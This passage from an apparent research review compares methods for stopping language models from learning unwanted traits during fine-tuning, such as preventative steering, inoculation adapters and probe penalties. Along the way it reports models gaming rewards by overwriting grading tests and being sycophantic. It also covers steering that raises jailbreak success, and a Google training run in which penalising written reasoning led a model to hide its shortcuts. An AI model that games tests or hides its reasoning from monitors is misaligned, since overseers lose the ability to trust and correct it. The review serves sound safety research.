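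*Shifting the Gradient* reports this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers fine-tuned on malicious answers. At the start of training, the gradient pushed the activations towards the trait without the vector and away from it at a strength of 2. Up to a strength of 1, the vector lowered the loss on the malicious answers, as it should if it merely supplies the trait. Stronger vectors raised the loss, yet they protected the model better:

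| Strength in training | Malice score afterwards (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

Strong preventative steering therefore both reduces the training pressure toward a trait and trains the weights against it. Consistent with this, when the researchers continued training an already malicious model, steering at strength 2 left its score 61 points lower than the same training without steering. Preventing any push along the trait's direction weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversed gradient is only part of the explanation.

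If the account is right, subtracting the vector during training should make the model learn more of the trait. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani et al., 2026) found that this happened for a language but not always for misconduct. Subtracting a Spanish vector while training on answers in three languages made the model use much more Spanish, but subtracting an "evil" vector while training on false trivia answers did not increase misalignment.

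Steering against one trait during training can also stop the model from learning another. When the malicious training data was written entirely in capitals, the model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals without steering, but only 50.8% at a steering strength of 2. Strengths of 3 and above nearly eliminated the malice but also blocked the capitals. Developers who want the model to learn something useful from the same data therefore have to accept some of the unwanted trait or lose some of what they want.

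Preventative steering preserves more of what a model learns in training than steering in use does. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more, perhaps because it had learned to answer even when its confidence was low. They then applied each method just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering in use. Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while steering in use lowered them.

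Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below their levels in the original model, and MMLU scores hardly changed. The calculation above predicts the drop in sycophancy and hallucination, since data that fit a reading of 0 leave the model at −ε. But neither experiment tested whether the model still refused harmful requests.

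### An audit of preventative steering

In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues ran that test in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data showing hallucination or sycophancy and raised the strength of the matching vector from 0 to 3. Capability scores suggested that steering was harmless. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the answers stayed coherent.

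Refusals changed a great deal. The table shows how many requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the models fulfilled after training on hallucination data:

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: no steering | Strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

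Harmful compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, while hallucination fell by at most 30. Most of the change in refusals came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. *Shifting the Gradient* also found preventative steering weak against hallucination, which fell from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi had more success, but they steered every layer instead of one, and their data contained true facts instead of hallucinated answers.

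The extra refusals may partly restore what the models lost in training, because the hallucination data had apparently made them refuse fewer harmful requests. Without steering, Llama fulfilled 61% of the harmful requests after training on hallucination data and 8% after training on sycophancy data. One possible reason is that hallucinating less and refusing more both involve declining to answer. If so, steered models might also decline more harmless requests, but the audit tested only unsafe ones.

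Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects on safety, and the direction of those effects varied between tests. StrongREJECT scores how useful a model's answers are to someone with a harmful request, and the XSTest column shows compliance with a third set of unsafe prompts. A lower score is safer on all three tests.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | – | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
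| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% → 14% | 17% → 5% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% → 48% | 67% → 61% | 42% → 59% |

Steering appeared to make the largest model safer on StrongREJECT but less safe on XSTest, so a developer who ran only one of these benchmarks would have missed the conflict. Each figure comes from a single training run without a confidence interval, so the smaller changes could be noise. The fall in harmful compliance after hallucination steering is much less likely to be noise, because it was large in all three models.

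The audit's results don't show whether preventative steering is better than steering in use. Tang and colleagues applied steering in use to the original models, whose trait scores were between 4% and 34%, and it brought the scores below 6%. Preventative steering had a much harder task, because it had to counteract fine-tuning that otherwise raised the scores to between 89% and 100%. The researchers also ran the safety tests only on the models with preventative steering.

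### Why unrelated vectors weaken refusals

Experiments with steered models suggest how a vector for one trait can also affect refusals. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) treats refusal as a threshold. If a model refuses when *w*·*h* is high enough, then adding α*v* shifts this score by α(*w*·*v*) on every prompt. The shift is zero only if *v* is perpendicular to *w*. This is the same constant as in the worked example, but here it affects refusals, which nobody intended to change.

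Steering can correct a small problem while causing a much larger one. Steering Llama 3 8B towards compliance lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the share of plainly harmful requests it fulfilled from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector for formatting output as JSON raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then tested them with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the share of successful attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In five of the models, the overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction closely predicted this change, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no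 such relationship. Removing the overlapping part of each vector reduced its effect on attack success.

Corrections usually subtract a vector, so the sign of its overlap with the refusal direction matters. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems pointed partly towards refusal, so adding it made the models safer. Subtracting it to discourage such coordination would push the models away from refusal.

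The same explanation might apply to the audit. If the hallucination vector points away from refusal, training against it also pushes the model towards refusal. Tang and colleagues suspect this kind of overlap but did not measure it.

Tests on ordinary harmful requests can miss the damage steering does to a model's safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé used five methods to make four models refuse fewer harmless requests, while trying to preserve refusals of harmful ones. On plain harmful requests, the safety score (the share of responses without harmful content) changed by −10 to +5 points. When they put a jailbreak in front of the same requests, the score fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial tests whenever the steering vector, layer or strength changes.

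### Steering inside reinforcement learning

Steering vectors have a different use in reinforcement learning, which can reinforce a good response only if the model sometimes produces one. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a user's misleading remark leaves the model with a 5% chance of answering correctly, 77% of groups of five contain no correct answer. Every response in such a group gets the same score for correctness, so the model learns nothing from it.

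Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, published in May, use steering to make the rare behaviour more common:

1. A stronger model rewrites answers to show more or less of the desired behaviour, and the difference in activations gives the steering vector.
2. The model answers each question several times at different strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
3. Each response gets a reward for correctness plus a bonus proportional to its strength.
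4. Training makes the better responses more likely *without* the vector.

If steering raised the chance of a correct answer to 40% for two of the five responses in each group, the share of groups with no correct answer would fall from 77% to 31%.

VSPO and preventative steering both add a trait's vector during training, but with opposite results. Preventative steering keeps the vector on when computing the loss. VSPO uses the vector only to generate responses, then trains the unsteered model to reproduce them, which puts the behaviour into the weights.

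On questions accompanied by misleading statements, VSPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2%, higher than any other training method tested. In a second test, which trained the model to explain its answers as an expert would, VSPO raised its expertise score from 26.3 to 64.3. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for expert explanations reached only 30.6, and its answers were less accurate (63.5% against 75.4% with VSPO). *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to maths. It uses a vector that separates correct from incorrect answers to obtain a training signal even from groups in which every answer is wrong.

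Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that VSPO depends on the quality of its vector. The bonus rewards stronger steering, whether or not the response shows the desired behaviour. If the vector also makes the model more compliant with harmful requests, training could reinforce that too, and switching off the vector would no longer undo it. The main experiments measured accuracy and the chosen behaviours, so they do not show how often this happens.

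## Which corrections hold up on new tasks and prompts?

Researchers usually introduce a correction by testing it on data that suits it, so the results poorly predict how well it works on other tasks. A fairer comparison applies several corrections to the same training data, in which a desired and an undesired trait appear together, and then measures both traits on inputs unlike that data.

### Measuring both traits

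A correction can suppress the undesired trait simply by stopping the model from learning. With a learning rate of zero, for example, the model picks up no bad habits, but it picks up nothing useful either. *Inoculation Adapters* therefore puts both traits on common scales:

*D* = (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

*U* = (*u* − *u*₀) / (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

The scores *d* and *u* measure how strongly the corrected model shows the desired and undesired traits on new inputs, and *d*₀ and *u*₀ are the original model's scores. The score *d*₁ comes from a model trained on clean data with only the desired trait, and *u*₁ comes from a model trained normally on the mixed data. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

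The difference *D* − *U* is 1 for a perfect correction. It is 0 for an untrained model (0 − 0), even though that model has the best possible *U*. It is also about 0 for ordinary training (1 − 1) and 0 for a correction that halves everything the model learns (0.5 − 0.5).

The choice of traits can also make a method look more selective than it is. Suppose the desired trait is narrow, such as giving bad medical advice when asked about medicine, and the undesired trait is misbehaving on other subjects. Any method that prevents learning from spreading beyond the training topic will then look selective, although developers usually want useful traits to spread. The tests of GRASP on insecure code and medical advice have this weakness. *Inoculation Adapters* avoids it by using pairs of traits that both spread to unrelated inputs.

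The most common undesired trait in these comparisons is emergent misalignment. It is a good test of whether corrections hold up on new tasks, because the test questions are unrelated to the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced it through reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so the effect is not limited to one kind of training.

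Rates from different studies are not directly comparable. According to Nadaf, in the original experiments with GPT-4o, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code experiment on an open coding model, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8% of all answers.

### How inoculation adapters work

Inoculation prompting requests the undesired trait in the training prompt, and preventative steering supplies it through a vector. An inoculation adapter supplies it through extra weights:

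1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait.
2. Attach this adapter to the model and freeze it. Then add a second adapter, the task adapter, and train it on the mixed data.
3. Remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

In the second step, each adapted matrix computes *Wx* + *B*₁*A*₁*x* + *B*₂*A*₂*x*, and training changes only the task adapter, *B*₂*A*₂. The frozen inoculation adapter, *B*₁*A*₁, already produces the undesired trait, so learning the trait in the task adapter lowers the loss less. In most of the experiments, the training loss did start lower with the inoculation adapter attached. The inoculation adapter's contribution also varies with the input, while a fixed steering vector's does not.

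The drawback is that the model may learn the desired trait in a form that depends on the undesired one, and then lose part of it when the inoculation adapter comes off. The researchers give this explanation in *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a summary of the work. To reduce the dependence, they designed two variants with gates. A gate *g* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the input, that turns each component of the inoculation adapter up or down:

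- **Gated adapter:** *B*₁(*g* ⊙ *A*₁*x*) + *B*₂*A*₂*x*
- **Complementary gates:** *B*₁(*g* ⊙ *A*₁*x*) + *B*₂((1 − *g*) ⊙ *A*₂*x*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Training adjusts the gates along with the task adapter, but the gates' learning rate is 30 times the adapter's. With complementary gates, a fully open gate switches off the matching component of the task adapter, so that component learns nothing from that token. Developers remove the gates before deployment too.

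### The French experiment

In one setup, the desired trait was answering in French and the undesired trait was emergent misalignment. The researchers took 5,000 questions about extreme sports with reckless answers and used GPT-4.1 to translate the answers into French. GPT-4.1 also wrote harmless French answers as the clean reference data.

The researchers trained the inoculation adapter on different data, about 5,000 general conversations whose answers Qwen3-32B had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. They froze this adapter, attached it to Qwen2.5-7B and trained a new task adapter on the French sports advice. After removing the inoculation adapter, they asked the model each of the 48 general questions ten times.

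The plain and gated adapters suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, while producing about as much French. The version with complementary gates performed about as well as inoculation prompting.

### Nine setups, five methods

The full comparison covers five model families:

| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | stating its confidence | poetic style |
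| Llama 3.1 70B | academic sources | misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | technical terms | misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | advertising | misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | capitals | hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | capitals | sycophancy |

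The researchers compared inoculation adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation during fine-tuning and a drift penalty. The drift penalty punishes the model for moving away from its original predictions:

loss = task loss + λ Σ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*) / *p*₀(*t*))

The sum, taken over possible next tokens *t*, is the KL divergence of the new model's probabilities *p* from the original's *p*₀. The researchers averaged it over ordinary instructions unrelated to either trait. If a token's probability rises from 1% to 50%, the sum is about 1.61 whether the token belongs to an insult or a French greeting, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the change is desired.

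On average across the nine setups, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the undesired trait most, but it kept less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated adapter kept about as much of the desired trait as preventative steering and suppressed the undesired trait more. Complementary gates kept about as much of the desired trait as ordinary training and suppressed the undesired trait about as much as preventative steering. Concept ablation gave a worse trade-off, and the drift penalty did worst overall.

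The results varied greatly between setups, and the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to tell how much the adapters improve on the best older methods. The researchers reported the best of three versions of inoculation prompting and of preventative steering in the four setups with emergent misalignment, and the best of three drift penalties in all nine setups. This favoured the older methods, because the researchers made no such selection for the plain adapter. However, three of the nine setups involved traits that prompts could not reliably elicit, which favoured the adapters.

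### Traits that prompts cannot elicit

In the cipher setup, no prompt could bring out the undesired trait before training, because the model did not yet have the skill. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr".

Although the training answers were all in enciphered French, all three kinds of adapter produced models that answered in plain French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

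In the hate speech setup, the model refused to follow the inoculation prompt, and prompting again failed while the adapters succeeded. The third setup used a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers had to attach a temporary instruction-following adapter while training the inoculation adapter, so that the inoculation adapter would learn only sycophancy. All three kinds of adapter then reduced sycophancy somewhat, and no other method did. Preventative steering, another alternative to adapters besides prompting, did well in two of the three setups.

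### Tests for conditional behaviour

Unlike an inoculation prompt, an inoculation adapter has no wording that later prompts could resemble, and developers remove it before anyone uses the model. The researchers looked for conditional behaviour in three setups, using four kinds of system prompt. For the sports data, the prompts either denied the inoculation prompt ("You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice"), copied its structure with harmless content, shared a keyword with it, or described a job in the same field, such as selling sports equipment.

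A prompt may also change the original model's behaviour, so the researchers define the strength of a trigger as a difference between two changes:

strength = (trained model with the prompt − trained model with a neutral prompt) − (original model with the prompt − original model with a neutral prompt)

If a prompt raises the trait from 2% to 12% in the trained model and from 1% to 6% in the original, the strength is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points.

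After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt brought the trait back. The plain adapter added no detectable triggers in any of the three setups. The gated adapter added weak triggers in one setup, and complementary gates added clearer triggers in two, though these were still weaker than those from inoculation prompting. The variants that kept more of the desired trait were also easier to trigger.

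Handwritten prompts can miss triggers, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search for them in two setups. It held 20 conversations with each model, and the researchers pooled the 50 most harmful prompts from each. These prompts did not make models trained with a plain or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. Direct requests, however, often brought out the undesired trait more strongly after training with an adapter than after training on clean data.

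Two control experiments support the idea that the adapter works by supplying the trait. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the desired and undesired traits in several setups, but it suppressed the undesired trait much less than the adapter trained on that trait did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training with *any* coherent adapter and then removing it, as with irrelevant prompts in inoculation prompting.

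Africa and Holmes later tested an inoculation adapter on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The training data paired reckless sports advice, the undesired trait, with historical background, the desired one. The adapter weakened the response to the inoculation prompt in two of the three models, but it erased the historical background. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' stratified prompting kept more of the desired trait and leaked less of the undesired one, but it had the help of clean examples, which the adapter lacked.

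The same experiments include gradient routing, which sends what the model learns from flagged examples into extra weights and then deletes those weights. On programming problems with hard-coded solutions, this strong suppression came with fewer correct solutions. When prompts asked for hard-coding, Gemma 4 31B hard-coded 80.1% of the time after stratified prompting and 2.4% after gradient routing, but its share of correct solutions was 67.0% after stratified prompting and 32.3% after gradient routing. The difference in correct solutions was smaller for OLMo 3.1 32B, with 60.3% after stratified prompting and 49.9% after gradient routing.

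### Defences for a fine-tuning service

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a defence that works on data the companies have not seen. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five defences for this purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. A good defence had to prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn the narrow task, even though that task was harmful.

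One defence mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues improved it by choosing conversations that misaligned models predict much less accurately than an aligned model does. They scored each conversation as (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₀ + ε), where *L*₁ is the average loss of several misaligned models, *L*₀ is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. They added the highest-scoring conversations to the training data but left out refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent.

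The table shows averages across the four datasets. "Broad" is the percentage of answers to general questions that are misaligned, and "narrow" is the same percentage for questions from the training subject.

| Training | 7B: broad | 7B: narrow | 32B: broad | 32B: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| drift penalty on predictions | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| drift penalty on activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
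| preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| 5% random harmless data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Inoculation prompting did little to reduce broad misalignment in the smaller model but removed most of it in the larger one. Preventative steering suppressed misalignment most at both sizes, but in the larger model it also blocked most of the narrow learning. The selected data gave the best balance between suppressing misalignment and preserving the narrow learning. Each misalignment score comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

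The drift penalty did far better in Kaczér and colleagues' study than in *Inoculation Adapters*. This could be because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data itself instead of to unrelated text, and because they counted narrow learning as success, which favors methods that stop traits from spreading.

The penalty can prevent a model from learning a harmless task. When models had to learn algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary training reached 30% accuracy on the easiest version, and training with the penalty reached 0%. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where models scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. The harm depends on how much the model has to change, although these two tasks do not show how often the penalty would impair learning on real tasks.

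Preventative steering caused no loss on either of those tasks but failed in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, while adding a strong "evil" vector during training lowered it to 38%. One likely reason is that the vector also disturbs the answers the model writes and then learns from. With inoculation prompting, accuracy still reached 91%.

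### When steering away backfires

Drake and Eberstadt tested two corrections on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they fine-tuned on insecure code with a LoRA adapter. Without a correction, 4.75% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Projecting out a persona direction during training lowered this to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 4.4%. An inoculation prompt that presented the code as a requested security exercise lowered the misaligned share to 0.0%, but the share of insecure code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%. Each result comes from one training run.

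In their other main experiment, they fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona vector, the reverse of preventative steering. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while subtracting random vectors resulted in 15.5% to 19.4%. The earlier calculation for preventative steering predicts an increase, because subtracting a full vector (ε = −1) moves the model's own reading to 2 instead of 1.

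Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction is safe only when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is open. Their experiment is weaker evidence against projection than against subtraction, because training can offset a subtraction by changing the weights to add the trait back, whereas a projection deletes whatever the weights add along that direction. Nadaf used projection while training on openly bad advice, and both the misalignment and the narrow behaviour disappeared. But Nadaf also used LoRA and a different model size, so comparing the two results does not show whether projection made the difference.

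### Does a correction carry over between datasets?

Inoculation adapters seem to be reusable, which would save developers from building a new correction for each task. In six setups, adapters trained on unrelated conversations suppressed the undesired trait about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the task. The selected harmless data also worked on a new task. Kaczér and colleagues chose the examples for the code experiment using models misaligned by legal, medical and security data, and broad misalignment in the 7B model still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%.

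Concept directions carried over less well in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. Removing a medical model's own persona direction while the model was in use lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction derived from insecure code did not help. When activations were rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the two persona directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Directions from other pairs of harmful datasets had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12, whereas those from repeated training on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

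### Comparisons still missing

No correction comes first in all these studies. The order changes with the model, the data and the desired trait, and stronger suppression usually costs some of what the model should learn. The studies also overlap too little to support a common ranking:

| Method | *Inoculation Adapters* | Kaczér and colleagues | Drake and Eberstadt | Africa and Holmes | Gilligan-Lee and colleagues |
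|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inoculation prompting | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| preventative steering | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| ablation during fine-tuning | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| drift penalty | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| inoculation adapters | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| added clean or harmless data | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| GRASP | – | – | – | – | yes |

No published test appears to compare GRASP with inoculation prompting, preventative steering or inoculation adapters on the same task. The same is true of attribution penalties, and of answer matching and activation matching as ways to learn selectively from mixed data. The two most promising ways of adding good examples, stratified prompting and the selected harmless conversations, have not been compared in one experiment either.

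## What happens when the training objective rewards the unwanted strategy?

Most of the comparisons so far end after one short fine-tuning run. Developers usually keep training, and their data and rewards may still favour the strategy they tried to remove. Training pressure is the pull of such data and rewards on the weights. Whether a correction lasts depends on how strong this pressure is and how the correction counters it.

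### The pull in the worked example

Suppose a correction has succeeded in the worked example, leaving a weight of 1.39 on the reliable feature and 0 on the cue. Dropping the cue lowers training accuracy by 15 points and raises the training loss by 0.34.

If developers now return to the original data, the gradient for the reliable feature is zero, because 1.39 is already the best weight for a model that ignores the cue. But the gradient for the cue raises its weight by 0.29 per unit of step size, almost two-thirds of the rate at the start of training (0.45). With a step size of 1, the cue overtakes the reliable feature on the seventh step, and accuracy in use falls from 80% to 50%.

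Holding the cue's weight at zero doesn't help if the network has another route to the same information. Any such route can lower the loss by up to 0.34, so training rewards using it. This may be why misalignment returned in a second epoch when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a labelled direction, and why a penalty can reduce the cue's attribution under one method while another method still highlights it.

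The corrections compared here handle the objective's pull toward the unwanted strategy differently. Counterfactual examples weaken that pull by changing the training data that creates it. In the worked example, developers need to add cue-reversed copies of only slightly more than one in five training cases. The cue then matches the label less than 80% of the time, so the reliable feature outweighs it.

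A penalty opposes the training objective's pressure toward the unwanted strategy but doesn't remove it, so the outcome depends on whether the penalty or the pressure is stronger. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduce that pressure only while the prompt or steering vector is present. If developers later train on the same data without it, the full pressure returns.

### When a wanted solution scores as well

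A second version of the example adds a legitimate feature *g*, which always equals the cue in training, so both match the label 95% of the time. In use, *g* still matches the label 95% of the time, but the cue matches it only half the time.

The training loss now depends only on the sum of the two weights and is lowest when that sum is 2.94. Ordinary training from zero splits this equally between them, and the model scores 87.5% in use. A penalty on the cue's weight, however small, eventually moves the whole 2.94 to *g* and raises the score to 95%. Without *g*, the penalty's strength λ had to exceed 0.072 before any answer changed. The correction also lasts, because further training on the original data would not move weight back to the cue.

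Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to good performance. If good performance requires the unwanted strategy, a correction has to withstand the full pressure of optimization. If a wanted solution performs nearly as well, the correction only has to outweigh a small difference in performance. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, therefore expects methods that use internals in training to work best when they influence how a model generalises.

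Training a model to write insecure code can also make it malicious on unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. Nothing in the training data rewards that malice, and the model can learn to write insecure code without it. This may explain why GRASP could remove the broad misalignment it tested for and keep 98% of the task score.

Reward hacking can earn more reward than honest work. Suppose honest work passes a programming test 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.4 and the shortcut earns 1. If a monitor catches 90% of shortcuts, the penalty for each one caught must exceed about 0.67 before honest work earns more reward on average. On an easy problem, where honest work always passes, any penalty is enough.

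Researchers have built test environments that reward the unwanted strategy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade its code, and it earns part of its reward in a medical conversation through sycophancy. *Steering RL Training* (2025) also trains a baseline model in an environment without the loophole, which shows how much a model can learn without exploiting it. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

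### Three ways to use internals in training

When the data or reward favours an unwanted strategy, developers may want to add a signal from the model's internals. Nanda distinguishes several ways to do so, which differ in what reaches the weights:

| Use of internals | What reaches the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| probe score in the loss | a gradient through the probe, showing how each weight affects the score | probe penalty in fine-tuning |
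| probe score in the reward | only the total reward for each response | probe penalty in reinforcement learning |
| fixed change to the activations | the ordinary task gradient, computed with the change in place | concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering |

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, use this formula for a penalty in the loss:

loss = *L* + λ*p*(*h*)

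Here *L* is the ordinary prediction loss, *h* is the average activation at one layer, and *p*(*h*) is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe. For a linear probe with weights *u*, the penalty's gradient with respect to *h* is λ*p*(1 − *p*)*u*. This gradient is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25λ*u*, and falls to about 0.01λ*u* at *p* = 0.99. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the clearest cases of toxicity, unless developers apply it to the probe's score before that score is converted to a probability.

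A penalty in the reward has a simpler form:

new reward = *R* − λ*S*

*R* is the original reward for a response and *S* is the probe's score for the unwanted trait. The optimizer has no access to how the probe computes *S* and only makes responses with a high total more likely.

The probe also doesn't have to read the internals of the model being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probes read a separate frozen language model that grades the responses, so training can affect their readings only through the text that the trained model writes. The reward probe needed 500 graded responses, which cost about $2.43. But because the grader sees only text, this method loses the main advantage of probing the trained model, which is access to information that the text doesn't reveal.

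### Early tests of probe penalties

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) was an early test of the reward formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. People often prefer agreement, so the model can reward sycophancy even though nobody intended it to.

Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe on the reward model's activations, using about 400 labelled examples. Some examples asked whether a film review was positive, and in those an answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong, so that the probe would not penalise agreement with a true claim. They then chose the penalty's weight, λ, so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much between responses as the original reward did.

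In the test, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They did this after the user had said "I really like the poem" and again after the user had said the opposite. For each remark, they measured how often the feedback was more positive than feedback given without any remark. The sycophancy score was the difference between the two rates. Starling-LM, an existing model, had rates of 70% after the positive remark and 7% after the negative one, for a score of 63 points. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would score zero.

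As the researchers chose from more comments, the gap grew under the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank when the reward included the probe penalty. With a smaller reward model, the gap shrank even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

These experiments did not change the language model's weights. Choosing the best of 32 comments can only select something the model already writes, so it applies much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps would. The result shows that a probe can correct a reward, but not that the correction would still work during reinforcement learning.

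Wehner and Fritz trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had received no alignment training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 toxic online comments, with and without the penalty in the loss. In another, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. Preference training then made the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one, without passing gradients through the probe. In a comparison run, a text classifier picked the replies instead.

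After training, the researchers checked how well probes could still tell toxic replies from harmless ones. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Held-out probes were not used in training, and new probes were fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on toxic comments | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| on toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
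| on toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, the model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. That rate rose during training on toxic comments, where the main loss rewarded toxic text, and the penalty barely slowed the rise. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 made little difference. In the runs that varied λ, toxicity was 40% without a penalty and between 32% and 42% with one, depending on λ and on how the researchers combined the probes. Toxicity fell during preference training, which didn't reward it. This agrees with the worked example, though the two training experiments also differ in other ways.

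The differences are uncertain because each toxicity rate comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so a three-point difference is only three replies. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, so the test doesn't cover the hard-to-see faults that developers would most want a probe for. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether preference training removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic replies.

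### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

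The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

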